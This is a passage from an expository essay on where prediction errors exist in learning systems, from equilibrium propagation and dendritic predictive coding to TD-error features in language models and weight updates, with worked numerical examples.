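Scellier and Bengio describe the errors in the second phase as "implicitly propagated", and *Harnessing uncertainty when learning through Equilibrium Propagation in neural networks* (2025) uses the same phrase. The phrase means that no special circuit carries the errors. An error is implicit in Dennett's sense only if it follows from explicit representations, which the lack of a special circuit does not guarantee. The output's 0.40 is a prediction, but it is much less clear that a hidden unit's 0.80 is a prediction of anything, or that its 0.86 is an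 outcome.

The method also still needs an error signal at the output. The pull on the output unit is always β times the difference between target and output, so whatever applies the pull must be sensitive to that difference. *Dependence of Equilibrium Propagation Training Success on Network Architecture* (2026) describes a variant that makes this more obvious, in which the trainer measures the error at the free equilibrium and applies it as a constant force throughout the nudged phase. In the two-unit example, the force would be 0.12, the output would settle at 0.52, and the estimate would be exactly 0.6. An error signal is therefore explicit at the edge of the network, while inside it there are only changes in activity.

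Engineers are interested in the method partly because physical devices settle into low-energy states without anyone calculating how. *Learning at the Speed of Physics* (2025), for example, applies the method to networks of oscillators. If an external computer recorded the device's two equilibria and subtracted one from the other, the difference would be explicit in the computer but not in the device.

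### Could synapses use activity differences?

Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Backpropagation and the brain* that the cortex does something similar. The cortex has many feedback connections from higher areas to lower ones, but it is difficult to see how they could deliver the separate error signals that backpropagation requires. They suggest that feedback instead changes the activity of the lower neurons, and that the differences in activity can stand in for the errors. If feedback raised a neuron's activity from 0.80 to 0.86, the increase would determine which way its synapses, the connections from other neurons, should change.

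For this to work, a synapse must respond to the difference in activity between two times. Scellier and Bengio offer two possibilities. In the first, the synapse weakens during the free phase in proportion to the product of the two activations, then strengthens by the same rule during the nudged phase. In the two-unit example, the weight would fall by 0.2 and then rise by 0.25, for a net gain of 0.05. But if the fall took effect before the nudged phase, the weight would be 0.2 during that phase, the output would settle at only 0.33, and the weight would end up at about 0.37, lower than it started. The synapse therefore has to delay the first change, or make each change small enough that the disturbance is negligible.

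In the second, the synapse changes only in the nudged phase, at a rate that follows the product's rate of change. As the output climbs from 0.4 to 0.5, the weight gains 0.05, and the synapse needs no record of the free phase. Scellier and Bengio link this rule to spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a synapse strengthens or weakens depending on which of its two neurons fires first. A neuron that is speeding up fires slightly more often just after an input than just before it, so a rule based on timing can detect the rise. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) describes an extension of equilibrium propagation in which the activations and weights change together throughout the second phase and still converge on the exact gradient.

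A rise in activity does not always mean that a prediction was too low. In the two-unit network, increasing the input from 1 to 1.25 would also raise the output from 0.4 to 0.5, although there was no error. A synapse following the second rule would strengthen in both cases, so learning must be switched on only when the target is pulling on the output. In Cummins's terms, the information that a rise is a correction is control-implicit, because it is carried by the phase the network is in. A brain learning this way would need some signal for the phases, as well as connections of roughly equal strength in both directions, which Scellier and Bengio acknowledge as an open problem for their model.

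### Error neurons and error dendrites

A brain could avoid separate phases by keeping the two things it compares in different places. The theory of hierarchical predictive coding describes the cortex as a series of levels, each predicting the activity of the level below. *Dendritic predictive coding* (Mikulasch, Rudelt and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways to build such a system.

Suppose a neuron in a middle level estimates the brightness of a patch of the scene. The level above predicts 0.4, and the input from the eyes is 1. If the two count equally, the neuron settles halfway, at 0.7. The input is then 0.3 more than the estimate, and the estimate is 0.3 more than the prediction, so the original mismatch of 0.6 has split into two equal errors.

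The classical version of the theory has a separate population of error neurons. One has an activity of 0.3 for the input and another has 0.3 for the prediction from above. The first pushes the estimate up and the second pushes it down, so the estimate stays where it is. Learning then changes each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by the activity of the neuron that made the prediction. For the connection that predicts the input, this product is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

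In the dendritic version, the subtraction takes place in the branches, or dendrites, through which the estimating neuron receives its inputs. An input of 1 excites a lower branch, and neurons that already account for the input inhibit that branch by 0.7, so its voltage settles 0.3 above rest. On the upper branches, the neuron's own activity of 0.7 is subtracted from the prediction of 0.4 arriving from above, leaving the voltage 0.3 below rest. The two voltages sum to zero at the cell body, so the estimate again stays at 0.7. The synapses on each branch change according to the local voltage. Mikulasch and colleagues show that the two versions are mathematically equivalent for both learning and perception.

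The dendritic version may represent its error explicitly, even though no neuron has an activity of 0.3. The branch has a voltage of 0.3, a physical state that varies with the difference and affects both the cell body and the nearby synapses. If these count as readers, the error is explicit on Dennett's definition. On Kirsh's criterion, it is explicit for the branch's own synapses but not for other neurons, which receive only the cell's output. The rope example was harder to classify because the net force was just the two pulls combined, whereas opposing currents in a dendrite produce a single voltage that an electrode could measure.

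Mikulasch and colleagues argue for the dendritic version partly because errors can be negative and firing rates cannot. An error neuron could signal negative errors by firing below a baseline rate, as dopamine neurons do, but cortical neurons probably fire too slowly for this. Separate neurons could signal positive and negative errors, but a single synapse needs both kinds to learn, and it is unclear how it would recombine them. A dendrite's voltage can represent both because it can go above or below its resting level. But the inhibition on every branch must closely match the excitation, and the brain would have to learn this match as well.

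Ordinary recordings can't easily distinguish the dendritic model from one with separate error neurons. In the dendritic model, a neuron fires when the summed error in its cell body grows large enough that firing would reduce it. An unexpected stimulus can therefore make the neuron fire more, as it would an error neuron. The survey *Predictive Coding with Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) describes networks optimised to save energy that also came to respond differently to expected and unexpected stimuli. Predictive coding emerged from their training without being built in.

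### Recordings from dendrites

*Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* provides the most direct evidence on what dendrites carry. Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues carried out the experiment at MIT, which announced in March 2026 that the paper had appeared in *Nature*. Researchers normally don't know how much a given neuron contributes to an animal's performance, so they can't say what its error signal should be. Francioni and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding the contributions themselves. In each of six mice, they chose two groups of four or five neurons and connected them to a pattern of stripes on a screen. Activity in one group turned the stripes towards a target angle, and activity in the other turned them away. When the stripes reached the target, the mouse got a sugary reward. The mice improved within a week,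 mainly by reducing activity in the second group.

Francioni and colleagues recorded each neuron near its cell body and far out on its upper dendrite. The two places were usually active together, but the dendrite's response was sometimes larger or smaller than expected from the response near the cell body. The researchers analysed the difference between the dendrite's actual and expected responses. While the stripes were approaching the target, this difference was larger in the helpful neurons and smaller in the unhelpful ones, and the pattern reversed while the stripes were moving away. This happened in all six mice. It also held when the analysis included only neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both situations, so it was not a by-product of the neurons' own firing.

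A single signal broadcast to all the neurons would have affected both groups in the same way, so the dendritic signals were specific to the neurons' roles, as backpropagation and related algorithms require. They were also weak. A computer using the leftover signals could distinguish successful trials from failures in the two seconds before the outcome with 57% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. After the outcome, it could distinguish rewarded from unrewarded trials with 63% accuracy.

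When the researchers activated inhibitory cells that act on the upper dendrites, the signals disappeared and the mice did not learn properly. This suggests that learning depends on the signals, but the inhibition also made the neurons active less often, which might have impaired learning by itself. Francioni and colleagues acknowledge that some of the dendritic activity may serve moment-to-moment computation and not learning, and that they do not know where the activity comes from. The experiment therefore does not rule out separate error neurons in another area that do the subtraction and send the dendrites only the result.

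The mouse results concern an error about a target and come from the upper branches, so they look more like the dendritic model of Sacramento and colleagues than that of Mikulasch and colleagues. In the Sacramento model, the upper branches compute how far the network's output is from a target. Mikulasch and colleagues instead put errors about the senses on the lower branches and predictions of the neuron's own activity on the upper ones. In 2022 they thought the evidence was mostly against the Sacramento model, though they allowed that the cortex might use both mechanisms for different tasks.

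Scheib and colleagues (2026) also recorded from the uppermost branches of cortical neurons while animals learned a movement task. Some errors led to a corrective movement and others did not, so they could separate signals about the error from signals about the correction. The extra activity they found in the branches after errors accompanied the corrections. If this activity represents anything about the mistake, it may be closer to "change course" than to "that was wrong".

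*Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026) compares the gradients in an artificial vision network with human brain activity. The gradients predicted activity in the visual cortex, but that activity did not follow the order in space and time that a backward pass would produce. This is evidence against the brain running something like backpropagation through its visual areas, and perhaps against versions that use activity differences, because a change at the output spreads backwards in those too. But brain scans average over many neurons, so they could miss small differences in individual neurons like those Francioni and colleagues found.

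### A difference between two moments

If an error exists only as a difference between two settled states, the system may not have it at any one moment. In the two-unit network, the output's activation is 0.4 at one time and 0.5 later, but it is never 0.1, the difference between them. Similarly, someone who plays a C on the piano and then the E above it has played a rise of four semitones, though the sound at any one moment was not a rise.

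If the synapse kept a trace of the earlier 0.4 while the output was at 0.5, both numbers would be present at once, and the error, which is their difference, would follow from them. Without a trace, the error isn't even implicit on Dennett's definition, because one of the two numbers it follows from is gone. It doesn't meet Kirsh's criterion either, because no computation can recover the lost number.

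One might instead look for the error in the transition. A moving car has a speed at every moment, even if a photograph doesn't show it. Similarly, when the nudged phase begins, the output is still at 0.4, but the target is already pulling on it with a force of 0.12. *Learning at the Speed of Physics* also notes that when β is very small, the updates during the nudged phase, before the network settles, match those of backpropagation through time step by step. Something that corresponds to the gradient is therefore present while the activity is changing.

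Once the three-unit network has settled in the nudged phase, however, the hidden unit is at 0.86 and its inputs add up to exactly 0.86. Its activity is the same as that of a unit that settled at 0.86 without any correction. The hidden unit's error has therefore disappeared by the time the comparison is complete, although the output still has a mismatch because the target keeps pulling on it.

A physical state at a single moment can represent a change over time, as the position of a speedometer needle represents a car's speed. The dendritic signals in the mouse experiment may be an example. Francioni and colleagues found that these signals followed whether the error was growing or shrinking, not how large it was. A helpful neuron's dendrite tended to be more active when the stripes were far from the target but getting closer than when they were close but drifting away. Something in the brain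 must have compared the error at different times to produce this signal. In equilibrium propagation, no separate signal represents the change. A synapse that follows the rate of change responds directly to the rise in activity, and only a stronger connection remains afterwards.

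## Error signals found in the activations of trained networks

In equilibrium propagation and the dendritic models, theorists decide where the error should be. Researchers can also record the activations of a network trained for another purpose and test whether they can predict an error from them. This is called decoding. As with an electrode recording from a brain, successful decoding does not show that any part of the network uses the information.

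### Learning while the weights stay fixed

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Jane Wang, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues trained a recurrent network by meta-reinforcement learning. In this method, a network practises on many related tasks until it can learn a new one quickly. A recurrent network's activity feeds back into its next step, so it can remember recent events without changing its weights. At each step the network received its last action and the reward that followed, and it produced a choice and an estimate of value. An actor-critic algorithm trained the weights on tasks such as choosing between two slot machines whose odds changed from game to game. Wang and colleagues then froze the weights. The network could still work out which of two new machines paid better, so this learning must have taken place in its activity.

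There are two prediction errors here. The training error is the actor-critic program's δ, which disappears when training stops. The in-game error is the difference between the reward the frozen network predicts from a machine and the reward the machine gives. The network receives the reward and outputs a value, so an outside program can compute this error with one subtraction. Wang and colleagues computed these errors and compared them with dopamine recordings. For example, if two targets regularly swap values, a disappointment at one should raise the value of the other. The computed errors showed this kind of inference, as dopamine responses do.

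But the network may never compute the in-game error. Like the learner that only averages, it could reach the same values another way, such as by counting its wins and tries. On this evidence, the network's activity implies the in-game error, but the experimenter has to do the subtraction to get it.

### TD learning inside a transformer

Language models are transformers, networks that split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keep a long list of numbers for each one. The list passes through many layers, or blocks, and each block adds to its values. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. A mechanism called attention lets each token's list take in information from the lists for earlier tokens. A transformer can improve at a task when its input contains examples of that task, although its weights stay fixed. Some researchers describe this improvement, called in-context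 learning, as a hidden change of weights.

In 2024 Jiuqi Wang and colleagues reported that linear transformers, a simplified version, discover TD methods when researchers train them on reinforcement-learning problems. It is possible to work out by hand how such a network could carry out TD learning. Suppose its input describes two transitions. The agent went from state A to state B without a reward, and then from B to the end of the episode with a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.5. Each transition has a slot in the residual stream, which starts out holding its reward. Each layer then changes both slots at once:

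1. It takes half of each slot's number away from that slot.
2. Because A leads to B, it also adds 0.9 times half of B's number to A's slot.

| After layer | Slot for A to B | Slot for B to the end | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.125 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

The number in each slot is always the TD error of that transition. After the first layer, the error for A to B is 0 + (0.9 × 0.5) − 0 = 0.45. The values in the last two columns are what a TD learner would have after the same number of rounds, and they approach 0.9 and 1 over successive layers. If the input ends with a question about the value of A, a further slot can compute the answer by adding up half of A's error at each layer. So each layer performs one round of TD learning on the whole input without changing the weights.

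In this network the error is explicit on both Dennett's and Kirsh's criteria, because it is a physical item that the next layer reads in one step and responds to as a difference. The example shows that a transformer can have an error signal that its own layers read, but not that a language model develops one when trained only to predict text.

### Llama's error features

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for TD errors in Meta's language model Llama 3 70B. The peer-reviewed version (2025) has the same main results.

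Llama has 80 blocks, and the residual stream holds 8,192 numbers for each token. Each number usually contributes to several concepts, so comparing the numbers one by one with the TD error would probably miss an error spread over many of them. Demircan and colleagues instead trained a separate sparse autoencoder for every block and every task. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that redescribes a long list of numbers as a combination of a few features from a large set. It computes each feature as a weighted sum of the original numbers, sets negative results to zero, and then tries to rebuild the original list from the features. Its training penalises both mistakes in the rebuilt list and the total activity of the features, so only a few dozen features tend to be active.

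They compared the features with the errors of a Q-learning program given the same experience. Q-learning is a form of TD learning that keeps a value, called a Q-value, for each action in each state. Its error is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the value of the action taken.

In the two-step task, Llama read instructions for a simple game and then picked "left" or "right". One choice led to an apple and the other to an orange, and neither earned any points. Llama then picked again and received points that depended on both choices. To do well, it had to learn that its first choice affected the points it could earn from the second. Each of the 100 runs had 30 episodes, with random choices in the first seven. Llama 3 70B scored well above chance and often found the best choices, while a version with 8 billion weights did no better than chance.

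Q-learning described Llama's choices somewhat better than a "myopic" learner that values only immediate rewards (scores of 2,729 and 2,864, where lower is better). A model that only repeated earlier choices scored 5,745, which is worse than guessing.

The feature that best matched the TD error was in block 34, with a correlation of 0.58, so the two share about a third of their variation. When Demircan and colleagues changed the rewards or the paths halfway through a run, the feature jumped much as the error did. When they set the feature to zero before each choice, Llama scored worse and its choices looked less like those of a Q-learner. Setting the feature least correlated with the TD error to zero did not make the choices less like Q-learning. Multiplying the error feature by −10 made features in later blocks match the Q-values and TD errors less well.

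In the grid-world task, fifty Q-learning programs learned to walk to a goal on a five-by-five grid, losing a point for each step and gaining one at the goal. Llama read the record of their moves and predicted the next one. Its predictions improved as the record grew, and were better with the true rewards than with random ones. The four features that Demircan and colleagues selected, from block 40 onwards, had correlations of at least 0.75 with the programs' TD errors. Setting all four to zero made Llama's predictions clearly worse, while setting four poorly matched features to zero made little difference. Myopic errors also correlated highly with Llama's features, so some of what Demircan and colleagues found probably reflects the latest reward.

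The graph task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk through a network of 15 words, arranged in three clusters, in which each word had four neighbours. After about 100 steps, it predicted the next word almost as well as possible, averaging 24.3% when the maximum was 25% because the four neighbours were equally likely. A TD learner can use such a walk to learn the successor representation, which records the expected number of future visits to each state, with later visits counting for less. Suppose the learner predicts 0.2 future visits to "horse" from "cake" and 0.6 from "gift". If it moves from "cake" to "gift" and the discount factor is 0.9, its error for "horse" is (0.9 × 0.6) − 0.2 = 0.34. The full error is a list with one such number for every word.

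Llama's features had a correlation of up to 0.60 with these errors, but at most 0.18 with a simpler surprise signal based on how unlikely the latest step was. The features also matched the successor representation (0.62) better than they matched a plain table of which word follows which (0.49). Setting the best error feature to zero in block 64 lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9% and distorted the clusters in the next block.

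This comparison distinguishes a TD error from one kind of surprise, but it may not distinguish it from a simpler signal that only marks the presence of a word. The formula for the successor representation adds 1 for the word the walk is currently on. If the estimates start at zero, the error for "horse" is therefore large on early visits to "horse", and a feature that marks the word's presence would partly match it.

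### What reads Llama's features

To find an error signal in Llama, an outside researcher needs a Q-learning program for comparison, an autoencoder for each of the 80 blocks, and a search through thousands of features in each autoencoder. Once the feature is known, reading it takes only one weighted sum per token, which a later block can compute in a single step. The feature in block 34 therefore meets Kirsh's criterion for any later block with suitable weights, and the interventions suggest that at least one part of Llama does depend on it.

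Dennett's definition also requires the mechanism to respond to the feature as an error, and the evidence for this is weaker. Demircan and colleagues found that Llama played worse without the feature and that later blocks held less accurate values. Both results could also occur if the feature carried something else that the game requires, such as how many points recent choices had earned. A more specific test would raise the feature just after Llama picks "left" and check whether Llama becomes more likely to pick "left" in the same state again. Lowering the feature should have the opposite effect. A positive result would be good evidence that something in Llama reads the feature as "better than predicted".

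The match is also with an average error. In the two-step task, the Q-learning program averaged its error over the last four transitions, a number Demircan and colleagues chose because it gave a good fit to Llama's behaviour and activations. In the other two tasks it averaged over the whole history. If the last four errors were −0.2, 0, 0 and 0.6, the average is 0.1. It would be the same if the 0.6 had come first, so you can't tell from it how the latest step went. Averaging makes sense because a transformer has all the past transitions in its input and can learn from them together, as the linear transformer does. But the linear transformer has a separate error for each transition, whereas a feature that follows only the average is more like a running score of recent surprises.

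In the grid world, Llama was predicting the next move, but the features tracked the errors of another learner, a Q-learning program. They tracked how much better or worse each step was than the program had predicted. Llama may represent such errors in the way a commentator may notice that a chess player is surprised, without being surprised as well. The two-step task is closer to Llama learning from its own mistakes, but the instructions described it as "an optimal reinforcement learning agent", so it may have been predicting how such an agent would play.

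In the graph task, features that matched the TD error reappeared soon after the intervention in block 64. Later blocks may have recomputed the error from the remaining activity, in which case that activity implied the error even while the explicit signal was missing. Alternatively, other features may have carried the error all along. Demircan and colleagues did not trace the computation from one block to the next, so the interventions do not show which explanation is right. They also note that their autoencoders work only for the tasks they were trained on and that they studied only one language model. Their results support an explicit signal better than decoding alone would, but do not establish what it is a signal of.

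### "Dopamine neurons" in reasoning models

A language model solving a mathematics problem writes several paragraphs of reasoning but is scored only on its final answer, which is either right or wrong. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) defines the value of an unfinished solution as the chance that the model will complete it correctly.

They estimated this value by having the model complete the solution repeatedly from the end of each paragraph. Suppose 4 of 10 completions are correct after the second paragraph and 9 of 10 after the third. The third paragraph has raised the value from 0.4 to 0.9, so its TD error is 0.5. (The discount factor is close enough to 1 to ignore.) This method takes a lot of computation, and only an outside observer can use it. A model writing a single solution has no access to the other completions, so its activations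 can reflect the error only through any estimate it makes of its chances as it writes.

Xu and colleagues then trained a probe, a small network that takes in the activations of one layer and predicts the TD error of the paragraph. For both training and testing, they used only paragraphs whose error was larger than 0.3 in either direction. This focuses the study on steps that made a real difference and removes some of the noise, though with 10 completions at each point, a solution whose true chance of success stays at 0.5 would still appear to change by more than 0.3 about 12% of the time.

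But the restriction makes it harder to tell whether a probe detects the error or only the value. If the value after a paragraph is 0.9, the paragraph cannot have lowered it by more than 0.3, because the earlier value would then have been above 1. Any such paragraph in the test must therefore have a positive error. Similarly, a paragraph in the test that leaves the value at 0.1 must have a negative error. A probe that detects only how likely the solution is to succeed now could predict the sign of the error in these cases, without any information about the change.

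Even with the restriction, the predictions were weak on average. Xu and colleagues compared several thresholds on a model with 7 billion weights and measured how well the predicted errors ranked the paragraphs (1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance). Averaged over all layers, the score was 0.15 with a threshold of 0.1, 0.28 with 0.3, and 0.19 with 0.4.

Xu and colleagues use "neuron" for a single number in the residual stream. They removed the probe's inputs in order of weight, smallest first, and it still predicted about as well when very few were left. They call the remaining inputs dopamine neurons, by analogy with the cells in the midbrain, and say that the analogy concerns only the computation. One of them, neuron 1517 in layer 5, rose sharply when the model found an important step in a problem it had seemed unlikely to solve, and dipped when the model made a logical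 mistake in one it had seemed likely to solve. Xu and colleagues chose these individual solutions as illustrations, but the same neuron was again among the top 50 in its layer on a second set of mathematics problems.

For each neuron, they subtracted its average over the whole response and divided by its spread before passing the result to the probe. The average includes paragraphs that come later. If a neuron's activation is 1 in the third paragraph, the probe receives a positive number when the neuron's average over the whole response is 0.5, and a negative number when it is 1.5. That average does not exist yet while the model is writing the third paragraph, so no layer could read the prepared signal at the time, however much computation it performed. A layer could read the raw activation or compare it with earlier paragraphs, but the decoding results are for a signal that can be computed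 only from the finished response.

Xu and colleagues also looked for value neurons, with a probe that predicts from the activations whether the answer will be right. They found that less than 1% of the neurons in a layer were enough for this. They then set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero and tested the model on 500 mathematics problems, of which it normally solves 75.2%:

| Layer | Accuracy without value neurons | Accuracy without the same number of random neurons |
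|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |

Removing the value neurons in layer 2 also lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 93.0% to 52.8%, and on science questions from 82.2% to 66.2%. It had little effect on two tests of factual recall. The model may need an estimate of its chances of success to reason, or these neurons may do something general that long solutions depend on more than short factual answers do. Some activations in the residual stream are always very large, and removing one can disrupt a model whatever it represents. Xu and colleagues also removed influential neurons chosen in several other ways, and none of these removals caused as large a drop in layer 2. They still list large activations as a possible confound and call the interventions preliminary.

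The experiments removed only value neurons, so they do not show that the model uses the dopamine neurons. The nearest evidence comes from a larger intervention in a model with 14 billion weights. Setting the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers to zero moved the peaks and dips of neuron 1517, while zeroing a random 20% changed its activity much less. This fits an error signal, which should depend on a prediction. But removing 1% of the value neurons in one layer can almost stop a smaller model from solving problems, so removing 20% could well change the activity of many neurons that have nothing to do with errors.

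In one of the study's applications, a search program uses the signal from the dopamine neurons. At the end of each paragraph, the model wrote four candidates for the next step, the probe scored them, and the search program kept the best. Averaged over three models, this solved 72.3% of the problems, compared with 67.3% for the best rival method and 61.3% when each model wrote a single solution by always taking the most likely token. The signal is therefore useful, and it is explicit for the search program, though perhaps not for the model.

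The value neurons seem to exist before any reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues compared the top 1% of neurons in a base model with the top 1% in a version others had trained further with reinforcement learning. Of the neurons in either set, 28% were in both, against 0.5% expected by chance. It is harder to judge whether the error result is as robust. Xu and colleagues thank Nell Watson for a preregistered independent replication but do not report what it found. In their own evidence, the activity of the dopamine neurons correlates with the error, but it may mainly reflect how well the solution is going.

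### A value without an error

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a representation of value rather than error. They studied Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba, using conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. In the next paragraph after the player discovers the rule, success becomes all but certain once the player writes the dash. Jiang and colleagues subtracted the average activation before this moment from the average after it. The resulting direction in activation space, which they call the value axis, distinguished text before and after the moment very well, even for rules they had not used to find it.

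Outside the game, on competition mathematics problems, activations also lay further along the axis when the model judged its answer correct than when it did not. They dropped sharply along the axis just before the model wrote something like "Wait" and changed its approach. Jiang and colleagues then steered the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations as it read and wrote. The model changed its approach less often when steered towards high value and more often when steered towards low value.

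A related study by Andy Han, the philosopher David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov identifies what they call a functional welfare axis. Han summarizes the work for a general audience in *How's it going?* According to Jiang and colleagues, reinforcement learning brings this axis into use, and steering along it also changes how often a model backtracks and its stated confidence. Judging by these effects, both axes concern how well things are going rather than how far they depart from a prediction.

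Value can be low when there has been no error. After its later stages of training, Qwen had some of its lowest values on prompts such as "is Taiwan China?", measured before it had written any of its answer, when nothing had yet gone worse than predicted. A negative error can also occur while the value is fairly high, as when a solution goes from almost certain to merely likely to succeed.

When there is no reward, a TD error measures the change in value, so a drop along the value axis corresponds to a negative error. If the value is 0.9 at one token and 0.4 at a later one, the error between them is −0.5, ignoring the discount. A transformer could compute this error because, unlike the network in equilibrium propagation, it keeps the activations for earlier tokens, and attention can fetch them. Both values are available at the later token, so the error is implicit there, and it is nearly explicit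 for any part of the network that fetches the first value and subtracts it from the second. Jiang and colleagues also cite Kumaran and colleagues (2026), who found that language models store their confidence near an answer and retrieve it later when asked. A model would need this kind of access to compare values, but the finding is not evidence that a model makes the comparison.

The steering results suggest that the level of the value matters, at least in part. Jiang and colleagues added the same amount at every token, which changed all the values but left the difference between one token and the next almost the same at the layer where they intervened. The model still changed how often it backtracked, so backtracking cannot depend only on a sudden fall. An experimenter could test whether the fall itself has an effect by raising the value during the first half of a solution and then stopping,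 so that the value drops back to its normal level without becoming low. If the model then wrote "Wait" more often than it does at that level without steering, some part of it would be responding to the fall.

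## Errors present only as weight changes

A training program can change what a network does without any activity in the network that corresponds to an error. After an update, the only trace in the network that it was wrong is a slight change in its weights. The weights may hold very little information about the error, and the learner may never have computed one.

### Two routes from 0.40 to 0.46

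The error-correcting rule and the weighted average of old value and reward give the same result in the worked example:

V + α(r − V) = 0.4 + (0.1 × 0.6) = 0.46

(1 − α)V + αr = 0.36 + 0.1 = 0.46

The lower formula is the upper one multiplied out, so both give the same result for every value, reward and learning rate, but only the upper one computes the difference, 0.6.

A leaking tank of water could follow the lower formula. Suppose it holds 0.4 litres. On every trial it loses a tenth of its contents, and then someone adds 0.1 litres if there was a reward. On a rewarded trial, the level drops to 0.36 litres and then rises to 0.46. If every trial is rewarded, the level approaches 1 litre, where the leak and the refill balance. No part of the tank measures how far the level is from 1 litre. Some models of synapses similarly combine a steady decay with strengthening after certain events.

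The tank's level still changes by exactly a tenth of the prediction error on every trial. An experimenter who found a synapse that changed in proportion to the prediction error would therefore not know whether the brain had computed the error. The device that subtracts can also send its 0.6 to an actor, or to anything else that needs an error, which the tank cannot do because it has no such number.

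### What a weight change leaves out

An observer has to know the learning rate to calculate the error from a weight change of 0.06. At a rate of 0.1 the error was 0.6, and at a rate of 0.2 it was 0.3. In a network the observer also needs the activation of the sending unit. At the same learning rate, an error of 0.6 with an activation of 0.5 produces the same weight change as an error of 0.3 with an activation of 1.

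Common training methods lose more information about the error. Adam, an optimiser (the part of a training program that changes the weights), divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size. On the first step this cancels the size almost completely, so gradients of 0.6 and 0.006 change a weight by nearly the same amount. Training programs also usually average the gradients from a batch of examples. If two examples have the same activations but errors of 0.6 and −0.6, the weight doesn't change, just as if the network had been right both times.

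Many reward histories can lead to the same final weight, even from a known starting weight. Suppose the value starts at 0.4 and the next two rewards are 1 and 0. The value rises to 0.46 and then falls to 0.414. A single reward of 0.54 would also have taken it from 0.4 to 0.414. The first history contains two large errors, 0.6 and −0.46, and the second contains one small error of 0.14.

One weight usually helps to store many things, as *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* also notes, so errors about unrelated subjects get mixed together in it. If a mistake about a cat raises a weight by 0.03 and a mistake about a lorry lowers it by 0.02, the weight ends up 0.01 higher, a change that reflects neither mistake alone.

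### Gradients last for one step of training

Backpropagation computes many errors, not just a single δ, but they don't last long. Suppose an input of 1 reaches a hidden unit through a weight a of 0.5, and the hidden unit feeds the output through a weight b of 0.8. The correct output is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1.

1. In the forward pass, the hidden unit has an activation of 0.5 and the output unit has an activation of 0.4. The program keeps both numbers for later.
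2. The program subtracts the output from the target and gets an error of 0.6.
3. In the backward pass, it multiplies this error by the hidden unit's activation, which gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for b.
4. It sends the error back through b, which gives the hidden unit an error of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The input was 1, so the number for a is also 0.48.
5. The optimiser adds a tenth of each number to its weight. The weight b goes from 0.8 to 0.83, and a goes from 0.5 to 0.548.
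6. The program discards the activations and the unit errors, and clears the gradients before the next step.

The numbers for a and b are the gradients with their signs reversed. While they exist, they are explicit for the optimiser, just as δ is for the actor and the critic, but they are not available to the network itself. The hidden unit's activation stays at 0.5 throughout the backward pass, and no unit takes the value 0.48. When the same input next arrives, the hidden unit's activation will be 0.548 and the output will be about 0.455. This output is better than the previous one, but nothing in the network's activity indicates that the previous one was worse.

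The same happens on a much larger scale when a language model learns to predict the next token. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.2, the backward pass starts with an error of 0.8 for that token and, for every other token, an error of minus the probability the model gave it. The model has already processed the text by then. The updated network trains on other text and may never process that passage again.

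Some information about the error remains in the optimiser after the weight update. Many optimisers keep a running average of past gradients, so that one unusual batch does not abruptly change the direction of the updates. If each new average retains nine tenths of the old one, a gradient still has about a third of its initial influence ten steps later. This fading record resembles a memory of mistakes more than anything in the weights does, but it is part of the training program, and engineers normally leave it out when they release the model.

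### Learning with no error for any weight

Evolution strategies are training methods that do not use a backward pass. The program makes many copies of the network, adds random noise to the weights of each copy, gives each copy a single score for overall performance, and moves the network's weights towards those of the copies that scored best. Researchers at OpenAI used such a method in 2017 to train networks to play Atari games and to control simulated walking bodies.

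The network from the last example can learn this way from four copies, in which the noise raises or lowers each weight by 0.1. The score is minus half the squared miss, so better outputs score higher.

| Copy | Weight a | Weight b | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | −0.106 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 | −0.168 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | −0.205 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 | −0.259 |

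Copies with the higher value of a have an average score of −0.137, and copies with the lower value average −0.232. Dividing the difference of 0.095 by the 0.2 gap between the two values gives 0.475, close to the 0.48 from backpropagation. The same calculation for b gives 0.292, compared with 0.3 from backpropagation. The program computes these estimates without calculating an error for the hidden unit or using information about how the weights are connected.

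The program doesn't need to compute the estimates. It can take the copies in turn and add a quarter of each copy's score to a if the noise raised a, or subtract it if the noise lowered a. The weight then moves from 0.5 to about 0.47, 0.43, 0.48 and finally 0.5475, almost exactly where backpropagation put it, though the program never holds a number that measures how wrong a was.

Here the scores still measure the distance from a correct output. In a game, the score could be the number of points each copy won, with no target or prediction. Only the differences between the copies' scores would then affect the weight. If all four copies had won the same number of points, the additions and subtractions would cancel and the weight would end up unchanged. The nearest thing to an error is a comparison between copies, which no single copy contains. A network trained this way can end up with much the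 same weights as one trained by backpropagation, so the weights don't reveal whether its training involved errors for individual weights.

### Reward and frozen weights

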